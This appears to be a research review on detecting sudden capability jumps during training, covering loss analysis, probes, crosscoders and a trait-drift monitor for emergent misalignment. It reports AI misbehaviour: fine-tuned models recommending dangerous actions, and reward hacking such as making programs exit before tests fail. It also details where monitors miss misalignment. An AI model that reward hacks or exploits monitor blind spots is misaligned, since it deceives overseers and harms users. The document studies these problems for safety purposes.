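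In one run by Elliott and colleagues, if training had stopped at checkpoint 2,000, the mouse would have gone to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The designer wanted a mouse that seeks cheese, but going to the corner was simpler and earned a good part of the reward. Elliott and colleagues suggest that gathering resources could be a similar shortcut for a more capable agent, because one general habit may be simpler to represent than a separate strategy for every environment, but they have not tested this experimentally.

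The link between the theory and real training is incomplete, and *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* names it as the main theoretical gap. A Bayesian learner moves to a better solution as soon as the free energy favours it, wherever that solution lies. Gradient descent has to get there in small steps and can stay in a worse solution for a long time, as in Ersoy and Wiesner's linear networks.

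Some evidence suggests that the two processes resemble each other. Hoogland and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chen, Lau and colleagues in which small autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input) went through sudden transitions under both kinds of learning, with matching changes in the LLC. The mouse's LLC also rose at each switch, as the theory predicts. If the theory is only an analogy, the LLC can still be a useful measurement, but a developer could not use the free-energy formula to determine when a jump occurs.

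Changes in training settings may also look like transitions. Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches led to a lower LLC in an image classifier. Lowering the learning rate during a run, as is usual, might therefore raise the LLC even if the model gains no new ability.

Finally, a dangerous ability may be too small a part of the model to show up in the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the start of in-context learning, to produce a separate stage in the whole model's LLC. Their estimates were also too noisy for them to draw conclusions about possible extra stages late in their language model's training, when a developer would expect the more advanced skills to appear.

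Measuring the LLC on selected text can make a rare skill easier to see, but someone has to select the text, and the choice affects the size of the signal. For one set of estimates, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* counted the loss only on closing brackets but averaged it over every position in the text. The size of the signal therefore depended on how often closing brackets occurred, even though the loss was already limited to those tokens.

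## Grammar and other skills that show only in part of the loss

If a model learns a skill that matters for one token in 100,000, and the loss on those tokens falls by 5, the average loss falls by 0.00005. Olmo 3 trains on 8 million tokens per step, so about 80 tokens in each step would need the skill. If the losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of about 3, chance moves the average for a step by about 0.001, which is 20 times the effect of the skill. A developer would have to average over hundreds of steps to see the change, and during those steps the model would also learn other things that lower the loss.

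A new skill is much easier to detect if you know which tokens to watch. On a test set of 1,000 tokens that need the skill, the average loss varies by about 0.1 by chance but changes by 5 when the model learns the skill. The main difficulty is choosing these tokens before anyone knows what the model is about to learn.

### Smooth curves as sums of small jumps

Averaging could hide a few jumps or many. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a smooth loss curve may consist entirely of small jumps. They hypothesize that a model's abilities are made up of separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most widely useful ones first. They also assume a power law in which the k-th most useful skill matters for a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(1 + α), where α is a positive constant.

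If every skill lowers the loss on its own tokens by the same amount, a model that has learned the first n skills has

average loss ≈ lowest possible loss + constant × n^(−α)

If a skill that comes up half as often also takes twice as long to learn, the loss falls smoothly as a power of the number of training steps, much like the loss curves developers see in practice.

To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 parity problems, similar to the one that Barak and colleagues studied. Each example included a code that told the network which problem to solve. The researchers set α to 0.4, which implies:

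| Rank of problem | Share of examples | Predicted learning time, relative to rank 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 1 |
| 10 | 1.4% | 25 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 630 |
| 500 | 0.006% | 6,000 |

On each problem, the loss stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, so the average declined smoothly.

Real text fits the hypothesis less well. The researchers compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped abruptly at one size, but for most it improved at several. Some of the abrupt drops may be noise, because the researchers had only one run of each size. The hypothesis can explain the improvement at several sizes if most tokens draw on several skills, but this is hard to test because enough small jumps added together look the same as steady improvement. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything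 a model learns is discrete.

If the hypothesis is right, developers could forecast when a model will learn a skill from how often the skill is needed to predict the training text. A skill needed a tenth as often as one learned at step 5,000 would be learned near step 50,000. Developers wouldn't have to look inside the model, but they would have to name the skill and estimate its frequency. The forecast also assumes that skills are independent. Michaud and colleagues doubt this, and induction heads, for example, depend on previous-token heads.

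### Grammar in BERT

Some skills are useful so often that learning them visibly changes the average loss. Induction heads cause a bump in the loss this way, and learning grammar also has a visible effect. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied how grammar is learned by BERT, a model with 12 layers and about 110 million weights. BERT learns by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides.

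Grammar links the words in a sentence. In "birds build ugly nests", "nests" is the object of "build" and "ugly" describes "nests". Some of BERT's attention heads come to follow such links, with different heads specialising in different kinds. To measure this, the researchers found the head that best predicts each kind of link, then counted how often these heads pick out the right word. They tested the model's grammar separately with BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 sentence pairs, each with one correct sentence and one incorrect one. One pair differs only in whether "these patients" respect "themselves" or "himself". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability.

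In three runs with different random seeds, the attention score rose abruptly just as the loss began to drop steeply. The attention score then levelled off while the loss kept falling, and the grammar score began to rise abruptly. Both rises began during the steep part of the loss curve, from about step 20,000 to step 30,000, so the attention score gave at most about 10,000 steps of warning. That is up to a third of the training time before the grammar jump, compared with about 16% in Howe's induction runs.

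The jumps remained when the researchers replaced the attention score with the average weight on the right word, and the grammar score with the relative probability of the correct sentence, so they do not come from the choice of metric. The order of the jumps is harder to confirm in other training runs. Five other BERT runs have public checkpoints, but both scores had already risen by step 20,000, and the checkpoints are too far apart to show which rose first.

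### Suppressing and encouraging the structure

To test whether the attention structure causes the grammar jump, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

A positive λ discourages the structure and a negative λ encourages it. The results are averages of three runs after 100,000 steps. GLUE measures how well the model does on other language tasks after further training on each.

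| Training | Loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Structure encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

With the structure suppressed throughout, neither jump clearly appeared, and by step 300,000 the grammar score had fallen further behind, at 0.62 compared with 0.75 without suppression. When the researchers suppressed the structure for shorter periods to shift the attention jump, the grammar jump still came after it. This is good evidence that the grammar jump depends on the structure or on something closely tied to it. But guessing would score 0.5, so the suppressed models had learned some grammar in another way.

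Encouraging the structure did not improve grammar and made the model much worse overall. Among 25 public BERT models, those with higher attention scores were not better at grammar either. So the useful sign for a monitor is when the score rises, not how high it gets.

The suppressed models are a kind of blocked run, but they cannot show how often the attention score would give a false alarm, because the suppression removes the signal along with the ability. A fair test would need models that form the attention structure without learning the grammar, a case like that of the language on which Howe's simple alarm failed.

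### The attention score as an alarm

Chen and colleagues date a jump to the point where the curve bends upward most sharply. For a score f measured every Δ steps,

bend at step t = [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

A developer would have to wait another Δ steps to calculate this, and could not know whether a sharper bend was still to come. If Δ were 5,000 steps, the wait would take at least half of the warning time. A threshold would be quicker, but the developer would have to set it using data from earlier runs.

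The attention score can be computed before a run finishes, but only on text in which someone has marked the grammatical links. The researchers also knew from finished BERT models that some heads follow such links. No one has an equivalent list of links for a skill such as finding security flaws in software.

Another of their measurements, intrinsic dimension, needs no grammatical labels. It is roughly the number of independent ways in which the model's internal representations vary from one text to another. It fell for most of training but rose between the attention jump and the grammar jump. A developer could therefore use a rise as a sign that something is happening, but not to identify what. The measure would first have to pass the test on blocked runs, which several general measures failed in the grokking experiments.

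The suppression experiments also suggest that developers should react carefully to an alarm. The suppressed models had their own jump at around step 6,000, apparently as they learned to use more distant words. Models did worst when the researchers lifted the suppression during this jump, and better when they lifted it well before it or afterwards. Chen and colleagues suspect that changing the training settings during a jump can do lasting damage. Pausing to test a checkpoint avoids that risk if training then resumes with the same settings.

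After that early jump, the suppressed models' loss declined smoothly, but their ability to fill a gap in a short excerpt improved in several jumps, first for the longest excerpts and later for shorter ones. The researchers found these jumps because they tested excerpts of different lengths.

### Splitting the loss without labels

Kangaslahti and colleagues developed a method called POLCA to find hidden jumps without choosing a skill beforehand. It splits the change in loss by token and by direction in weight space, where a direction is a particular combination of changes to the weights. It works in three steps:

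1. At regular checkpoints, the software finds the direction in which the loss curves most strongly. It adds this direction to a list, leaving out any part that earlier directions already cover.
2. For each token and each direction, it multiplies the slope of the token's loss along that direction by the distance the weights moved, and adds a small correction for curvature.
3. It adds up these contributions over time, which gives a curve for every token in every direction. For each direction, an algorithm then groups tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

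Suppose the weights move by 0.1 along each of two directions, and a token's loss has a slope of −3 along one and +2 along the other. These movements contribute −0.3 and +0.2 to the change in loss, but the ordinary loss curve shows only the total, a fall of 0.1.

The researchers first tried the method on a model with about 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. The model has to learn a rule for each digit of the answer, and it also has to carry. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits but not the carries. In the table below, a late breakthrough is one that starts after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off:

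| Method | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with late breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss curves | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by single weights | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

About half of random additions carry into a given digit, so 51% means almost no separation. Random directions take much less compute to obtain and detected carrying almost as well, but they missed nearly all the late breakthroughs.

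The 36% is less impressive than the result on carries. A breakthrough is defined by when a curve bends most, regardless of how sharply, so a gentle or noisy curve can qualify. A sudden change in loss along one direction also doesn't necessarily mean a jump in ability. In the groups that Kangaslahti and colleagues plot, the tokens' ordinary loss often stays smooth while their loss along one direction changes suddenly, which means the model's predictions for those tokens did not suddenly improve.

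They then applied POLCA to a model with 40 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. They started with 30 directions and dropped four along which the average loss rose. In 22 of the remaining 26, at least one group had a simple grammatical description, such as the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Grouping by ordinary loss revealed only one skill, the fairly simple one of continuing nouns that consist of several tokens. POLCA revealed more than the loss curve did, although the researchers refined the descriptions by hand after looking at examples.

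POLCA cannot currently give a warning because it uses the whole run. Some directions come from late checkpoints, the groups depend on complete curves, and the software discards tokens whose loss along a direction rises over the course of training. In the Wikipedia model, this filter removed more than half of the tokens for an average direction. A developer could rerun the analysis at each checkpoint using only the data up to that point, but the groups might change each time.

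POLCA doesn't require anyone to choose tokens in advance, but the sample must contain enough tokens that depend on a given skill. The Wikipedia analysis used 12,600 tokens and required at least 300 in a group. For the skill needed on one token in 100,000, a random sample would have to contain 30 million tokens to include 300 relevant ones. Each direction also has one number for every weight in the model, so storing 30 directions takes as much space as storing 30 copies of the model. Kangaslahti and colleagues expect that larger models would need directions that use fewer computing resources and less frequent checkpoints, which would make the groups harder to find.

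### Following single features through pretraining

Another way to avoid choosing a skill is to look for new features inside the model. A feature is a direction in the model's activations (its internal vectors) that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a plural noun. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), Ge, Shu and colleagues followed features through the training of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights.

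They used a crosscoder, which takes the activations of 32 checkpoints on the same text, at one middle layer, and combines them into a single list of features, only a few of which are active on any token. It then reconstructs each checkpoint's activations from these features, using a separate set of directions for each checkpoint. If a checkpoint lacks a feature, the feature's direction there has a length near zero, so the length shows how far the feature has developed. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to detect features at each checkpoint. The classifiers made fewer errors where the directions were longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

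Most features began to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Before that, the models mainly learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. Some features then appeared abruptly and others gradually, which only partly supports the idea that everything a model learns comes in jumps. The later checkpoints are more than 10,000 steps apart, too far to tell a sudden change from a fairly slow one. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) report in *The Birth of Knowledge* that features for particular subjects appear at clear thresholds in training time and model size.

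In the larger Pythia model, features that respond to the previous token formed between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and most induction features formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Pythia's induction heads had already formed by about step 1,000, so the later features probably reflect more specialised uses of induction. The gap between the two sets of features therefore doesn't show how much notice a developer would have had of the original jump.

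A more promising result for monitoring comes from sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb has to agree with a noun several words back. In the smaller model, features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of the phrase between the noun and the verb. Removing a few dozen of the 98,304 features was enough to disrupt performance on this task, and keeping only a few dozen was enough to recover it. A developer who knew which features to watch could see some parts of the ability form before others. But Ge and colleagues chose the features by their average contribution over all 32 checkpoints, including the last, so a developer could not choose them this way during training.

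The crosscoder also depends on later checkpoints, because it uses all 32 to decide whether a feature is active. A developer would have to train a new one whenever a checkpoint arrived, and the compute required grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) offers a more practical design that compares only two or three checkpoints at a time. Replacing the model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions raised the model's loss by less than 0.2 in most cases, and by about 0.35 when the checkpoints were far apart. A developer could use this design during a run to list new features since the last checkpoint.

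Rare skills are less of a problem for crosscoders than for POLCA. A skill needed once in 100,000 tokens would come up about 8,000 times in the 800 million tokens that Ge and colleagues used to train their crosscoders. The main problem is the number of signals. If one in a thousand of the 98,304 features formed suddenly between two checkpoints, the developer would have about 100 changes to examine from a single layer of a small model. These changes would be real, but hardly any would matter for safety.

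Another language model could sort the features first. Ge and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 describe 100 features from the texts that activated them most strongly, and rate how complex each one was. More complex features tended to peak later in training, but the correlation was only 0.31. The descriptions also cover only what a feature responds to. A feature that responds to computer code might help a model write code, find flaws in it or merely recognise it, and the developer would still have to test the checkpoint to find out which. A developer who is looking for one particular behaviour can skip this search and build a probe for it.

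## Internal monitors on checkpoints: the case of emergent misalignment

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one concept from a model's activations. To build one, researchers run the model on texts with known labels, such as sentences with singular and plural subjects, and record the activation vector at one layer and one position in each text. They then look for a direction that separates the two groups. The probe's score for a new text is the dot product of its activation vector with that direction.

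To monitor a training run, a developer would run each new checkpoint on the same texts. A probe that is fitted once and then frozen gives scores that can be compared across checkpoints, but its score can fall just because the model now encodes the concept in a different direction. Refitting the probe at every checkpoint accounts for this change but requires labelled texts each time.

### Abilities encoded before they are shown

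The verb after "The keys to the cabinet" should be "are", because the subject, "keys", is plural. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted probes to predict whether the subject was singular or plural at 32 checkpoints of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. By step 512 the probe was almost always right, while the model's choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. Probes given only the prompt's tokens, or random numbers, stayed near chance, so the probe was reading something the model had computed.

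The gap can arise in the model's last step, where it scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation vector with that token's row in a matrix called the readout. Suppose the final vector is (1, 1) for plural subjects and (1, −1) for singular ones, and the row for "are" minus the row for "is" equals (0.3, 0). The model scores "are" 0.3 higher than "is" in both cases, even though a probe along (0, 1) would separate plural from singular subjects perfectly.

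In Pythia, the readout reorganises mainly between steps 512 and 1,600. He et al. also trained models with 31 million weights that differed only in how fast the readout learned. A faster readout closed the gap between probe and output sooner and barely changed the final loss. The timing of a jump in behaviour can therefore partly reflect when the readout catches up. This applies to smooth measures too, including the single-token probability that Baherwani et al. tracked.

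But the warning would be short. Step 512 comes after about 1.1 billion tokens, or 13 minutes at Olmo 3's average pretraining pace. He and colleagues found that outputs lagged the probes most early in training and later caught up on several tasks, so probes would probably give little notice of skills that appear late.

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, reports similar gaps in small models trained on eight tasks, including copying and arithmetic. Billa compared model and probe at the last checkpoint before the model got half the answers right. The comparison mixes two metrics, because the model had to get the whole answer right and the probe only one token at a time. The last column below raises the probe's accuracy to the power of the answer's length, as in the first section's table:

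| Task, smallest model | Model, whole answers | Probe, single tokens | Probe, implied whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy five tokens | 0% | 81% | 35% |
| Reverse five tokens | 2% | 83% | 39% |
| Add two-digit numbers | 43% | 75% | 42–56% |

The metric could explain most or all of the gap for addition, but it can't for copying and reversing, so in those tasks the activations probably did contain more than the model could use. Billa also warns that on some tasks, such as comparing two numbers, a probe can score well even on a model with random weights. A developer should therefore always test the probe on the untrained model first.

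The long lead in a second result from the same paper mostly reflects how late the ability came, as with Xu's alarms on SCAN. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, the effective number of dimensions in the activations collapsed by step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, roughly 49,000 steps before the model began to solve logical deduction puzzles. The same collapse occurred in the same early window on all seven of Billa's standard benchmarks.

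### Readable but not used

A model can also finish training and still not use information that a probe can read. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave Pythia models a list of names, each paired with a task, then some distracting text, and asked for the task paired with one of the names. With six pairs, guessing among the listed tasks would be right 17% of the time.

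At step 1,000, the model with 1.4 billion weights got 330 of 400 questions wrong, and the probe had the right answer for 23% of those. By the end of training, the model got 272 wrong, and the probe had the right answer for 83% of those. The probe's rise would have been a false alarm if taken as a sign that the model was about to master the task.

A model can also answer wrongly when information about the correct answer does reach its output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give the example of a model that always scores option A at 0, and scores option B at −1 when B is correct and −2 when it isn't. The model always picks A, but the correct answer can always be worked out from its scores. In their test at the final checkpoint, a classifier given only the model's scores for the candidate answers did about as well on the model's errors as one given its final activations. Developers may be able to get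 some of a probe's benefit from the outputs alone.

Researchers can test whether a direction affects behaviour by pushing the activations along it and seeing if the output changes. When Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed towards the probe's answer, they corrected 3 of 324 errors at step 1,000 and 174 of 271 at the end of training. A random push of the same size corrected 5 at step 1,000 and 21 at the end. The late model therefore responds to the direction, but this doesn't show that the model relies on it when nobody interferes.

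Probes can also miss changes inside a model, so a probe that detects nothing is weak evidence that nothing has changed. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf of models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, adding a vector to the activations steered the output even though three different decoders had failed to read the answer.

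### A change in disposition

Most of these experiments concern harmless skills. The most thorough test of an internal monitor on a safety problem involves emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples produces bad behaviour elsewhere. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on code with deliberate security flaws also recommended dangerous actions in conversations unrelated to code.

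Emergent misalignment is a change in disposition rather than ability, since fine-tuning changes how readily the model gives harmful advice that it could presumably have written before. It still tests the monitoring method, because the monitor has to detect an internal change between checkpoints and researchers can compare its alarms with measured behaviour. The runs are also short enough to repeat dozens of times, including with harmless data.

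*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) measured misalignment with 72 open-ended questions. GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and answers below 30 counted as misaligned. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its gradable answers were misaligned.

### Seven directions and a drift vector

The monitor tracks seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, the researchers wrote five instructions that express it and five that contradict it, and combined each with 30 questions. They ran these prompts through the model before fine-tuning and averaged the activations in each group:

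trait direction d = (average with the trait − average against it) / length of that difference

At each checkpoint k, they ran 115 neutral prompts, none of which mentions the traits, and averaged the activations into one vector h(k). The drift in trait t is

drift(t, k) = [h(k) − h(0)] · d(t)

where h(0) is the average before fine-tuning. The seven drifts form the drift vector. Dividing it by the length of h(0) makes models comparable, since their activations differ in size by a factor of up to about 80.

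A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then estimated the misalignment rate from the seven numbers. The alarm went off if the estimate exceeded 6%. The researchers fitted a separate forest for each of the four models, which had 7 to 9 billion weights, using runs with four datasets. They tested the forests on 36 new runs with three other datasets. Each run had 13 checkpoints, one every 10 steps, and 217 of the 468 checkpoints were dangerous.

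| What the monitor measures | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Drift along seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Drift along one "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of traits mattered. Seven directions for unrelated qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and random directions missed 43.9%. The headline figures may be slightly optimistic because they come from the best of three fitting methods. A second method, which had done about as well as the random forest on the calibration data, flagged 11.6% of safe checkpoints.

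### How an accurate monitor can give no notice

The model became dangerous in 24 of the 36 runs. In four of those runs, the alarm came before the behaviour crossed the 6% threshold. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in the other four. The median lead was zero steps, and the mean was 0.4.

The scoring explains much of this. An alarm counts as correct only if the model is dangerous at that same checkpoint, so an early warning counts as an error, and a monitor with a perfect score would have zero lead in every run. The monitor flagged five safe checkpoints, all in runs that later crossed the threshold. The four dangerous checkpoints it missed correspond to the four late alarms. All nine errors are therefore differences in timing, and five of them are early warnings, which a developer would want.

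Accuracy over all checkpoints is also a poor measure of timing because most checkpoints are easy to classify. The average dangerous run was dangerous at nine of its 13 checkpoints, and only those near the crossing can be used to measure how early the alarm comes. A monitor that raised the alarm one checkpoint late in all 24 runs would still classify 95% of the checkpoints correctly.

Nghiem and colleagues also trained the monitor to estimate the current misalignment rate. A developer could instead train it to predict the rate 20 steps ahead, or lower the alarm threshold, which would probably cause more false alarms. Either change would help only if the internal drift starts before the behaviour changes. An induction head needs a previous-token head to form first, but a shift in disposition may not require any such earlier step, in which case the activations and the answers would change together.

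The point at which the misalignment rate crosses the threshold is uncertain. With 72 gradable answers, a checkpoint needs only five misaligned ones to exceed the threshold. If the true rate is 6%, chance alone moves the measured rate by nearly three percentage points in either direction, so a lead of one checkpoint could come from noise.

The monitor takes less compute than the behavioural test. It needs one pass over 115 short prompts, whereas the test has to generate 72 answers and send each to a judge. A developer who can run the full test only every 50 steps could run the monitor every 10 and test as soon as it raises an alarm. That alarm might come up to 40 steps before the next scheduled test, even if the monitor's signal appears no earlier than the behaviour does.

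### Benign runs with the same prompts

The monitor raised no alarms in the 12 of 36 runs that never became dangerous, but this is limited evidence that its false-alarm rate is low. With only 12 runs, zero false alarms is compatible at 95% confidence with a true rate as high as 22%. All 12 runs also used the same dataset, number sequences with sinister associations, which was designed to cause misalignment but barely changed these models' activations.

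A second experiment is a fairer test. The researchers took 1,000 prompts per run from a dataset about extreme sports, whose original answers endorse reckless behaviour, and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each. They then trained each model on the reckless answers and, separately, on the safe ones. These benign runs serve much the same purpose as Howe's blocked runs, and the models are thousands of times larger than Howe's.

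Training on safe answers also changed the models considerably. In Llama 3.1 8B, the drift was 72% as large as with reckless answers, so an alarm based on the amount of drift could easily have given the wrong result. The seven-trait monitor predicted misalignment rates of 3.4% after safe training and 16.3% after reckless training. The measured rates were 0% and 22.2%. Across all 24 runs, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

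The monitor did poorly on Qwen 2.5 7B, which became only mildly misaligned. Only eight of its checkpoints were dangerous, and the monitor missed four of them. A monitor that detects only strong misalignment is least useful early on, when an alarm would help most.

### Where the monitor stops working

The main experiments used LoRA, which saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. When Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead, the same monitor missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints. It still ranked checkpoints well, and a lower threshold would have reduced the misses to 8.9%, but they could find that threshold only by looking at the test results. Under full fine-tuning, the drift levelled off within 10 steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA. Checkpoints were 10 steps apart, so most of the change was over before the first measurement.

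Monitors calibrated on the four smaller models also gave mixed results on two models with 14 billion parameters each. The random forest caught every dangerous checkpoint on Phi-4 and flagged 7.4% of the safe ones, but it missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints on Qwen 14B. Refitting it on Qwen 14B's own runs reduced the share it missed to 16.4%, but this requires a set of deliberately misaligned runs for each new model.

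The monitor never raised an alarm, at any threshold, on models that were already misaligned at the start of fine-tuning. This may be because its formula measures change since that point, so these models begin with a drift of zero. Refitting the monitor didn't solve the problem, since at thresholds up to 15% it then flagged every safe checkpoint.

Longer runs need another correction, because harmless drift accumulates. In benign runs of 626 steps, an alarm based only on the main direction of drift flagged about 69% of checkpoints. Adding the step number to the calculation and calibrating on a long benign run reduced this to between 0 and 2.8%, depending on the model.

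The monitor also depends on calibration data from similar kinds of misalignment. Without any harmful-advice datasets in the calibration data, it still missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in runs on harmful advice. When the researchers also removed the extreme-sports data, it missed 68%, and two of the four models had no dangerous checkpoints left for calibration. A developer can choose the traits in advance, but still has to produce misaligned models to find out how much drift is dangerous.

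### Looking for an earlier sign

Other research suggests that signs may appear before the misaligned behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tracked models, including one with 235 billion weights, as they learned to write insecure code. On average, 93% of the learning on the coding task came before any emergent misalignment. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping at an earlier checkpoint would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task performance.

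Progress on the training task is easy to measure, but it is a poor warning sign by itself because a model can master the task without becoming misaligned. The safe stopping points come from behavioural tests of saved checkpoints. They show that a developer who saves checkpoints frequently can go back to an earlier one, even if nothing warned of the misalignment in advance.

Some of the information may exist before fine-tuning begins. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could predict its detailed alignment scores afterwards. This could help a developer choose which questions to test most often, but it doesn't show when the change will happen.

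*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) alternates good and bad fine-tuning data and compares the direction of the LoRA weights across checkpoints. It looks for an abrupt turn, which it treats as a possible sign that misalignment has begun. The size of the weight change alone is a poor guide, since a monitor based on it missed half of the dangerous checkpoints in Nghiem and colleagues' comparison.

Misalignment can also emerge without a dataset of bad examples. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, studied a model that learned to reward hack. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task, for instance by making a program exit before its tests can fail. The researchers gave the model information about such tricks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from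 Anthropic's production training. Its misalignment scores on several tests rose when it learned to hack.

The start of hacking would therefore have given little or no advance warning of the wider misalignment. It could still be a useful trigger for further tests, because reinforcement learning produces attempts at every step and a checking program can search them for known tricks. Nghiem and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so it is an open question whether the seven trait directions would also move in a reinforcement learning run like this one.

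## Jumps during reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks

Developers usually have to build a separate test for each ability they want to track, but reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers already includes one, because a program marks every attempt the model makes. In several experiments, the share of correct attempts stayed near zero for a long time and then rose abruptly, in one case to nearly 100%. Developers could look for early warning signs in the few correct attempts made before the rise.

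### Why a group that always fails teaches nothing

Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The checking program may compare the answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or run the model's code on test cases. A common algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares them with each other. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes how it trained its reasoning models, gives the formula for an attempt's advantage. The advantage sets how strongly the update pushes the model towards that attempt or away from it:

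advantage = (reward of the attempt − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and one of 16 attempts is correct. The average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the correct attempt has an advantage of 3.9 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.26. The update makes the correct answer more probable. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

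A model that never solves a task should therefore stay at zero however long it trains.

### The DELTA experiments

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can get past this obstacle. The researchers built DELTA, a collection of programming tasks that includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen either before. In the puzzle family they studied most closely, the program must accept a tape only if it contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

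They used a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion weights. Its pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds, was 0% on these puzzles. When they rewarded only programs that passed every test case, the model made no progress, as the formula implies. They then tried training in two phases:

1. For about 100 steps, the reward was the share of test cases that a program passed. This score rose and soon levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct.
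2. From then on, only fully correct programs earned a reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed suddenly to nearly 100%.

A run of 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 processors, so the flat stretch in the second phase lasted about 32 hours.

The starting model may have been able to solve a puzzle occasionally, even though it scored 0%. With 100 test puzzles, pass@128 covers 12,800 attempts, and zero successes in that many attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average success rate as high as 1 in 4,300. But direct training failed, which suggests that successes were too rare to learn from until partial credit made them more common.

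The same thing happened when the researchers trained Nemotron, a 14-billion-weight model, on these puzzles, and when they trained the Qwen model on a related family of puzzles with more complicated patterns. Performance on the related family later collapsed, so a developer who had correctly predicted that jump would have learned little about the final checkpoint.

In a third replication, which used more ordinary code, the Qwen model had to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating containers. It could already solve a few of these tasks, so the researchers skipped the partial-credit phase. Success on the training tasks stayed near zero until about step 200, then jumped to about 70%. The trained model also solved 60 to 70% of tasks that combined skills it had practised only separately, up from almost none before training. After a jump, a developer would therefore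 have to retest related abilities as well as the one that jumped.

When a jump happens also depends on the training recipe. Sun and colleagues made it happen earlier by saving successful attempts and showing them to the model again. Training first on the related pattern puzzles also helped the model master the original family, but training first on equally difficult number puzzles did not. An alarm calibrated on one recipe could therefore be badly timed on another, as Howe found with grokking.

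### Counting rare successes

A success rate "below 1%" could be 1 in 10,000 or just under 1 in 100. Each training step used 768 attempts (16 at each of 48 puzzles), so the lower rate would produce about one success every 13 steps, or roughly one an hour, while the higher rate would produce nearly eight per step. Both rates look like zero on a chart that runs to 100%, but a developer who counts successes would easily notice the difference.

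Whether the count gives a useful warning depends on how the rate grows. Suppose each success raises the odds of later success by the same small factor. The rate then grows in proportion to its own square, because a higher rate produces more successes and each one adds more to it. After a fraction f of the plateau, the rate is the starting rate divided by 1 − f, the same curve that Barak and colleagues derived for parity. For a plateau of 450 steps that starts at 1 in 10,000:

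| Step | Success rate | Successes per 50 steps at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
| 225 | 1 in 5,000 | 8 |
| 360 | 1 in 2,000 | 19 |
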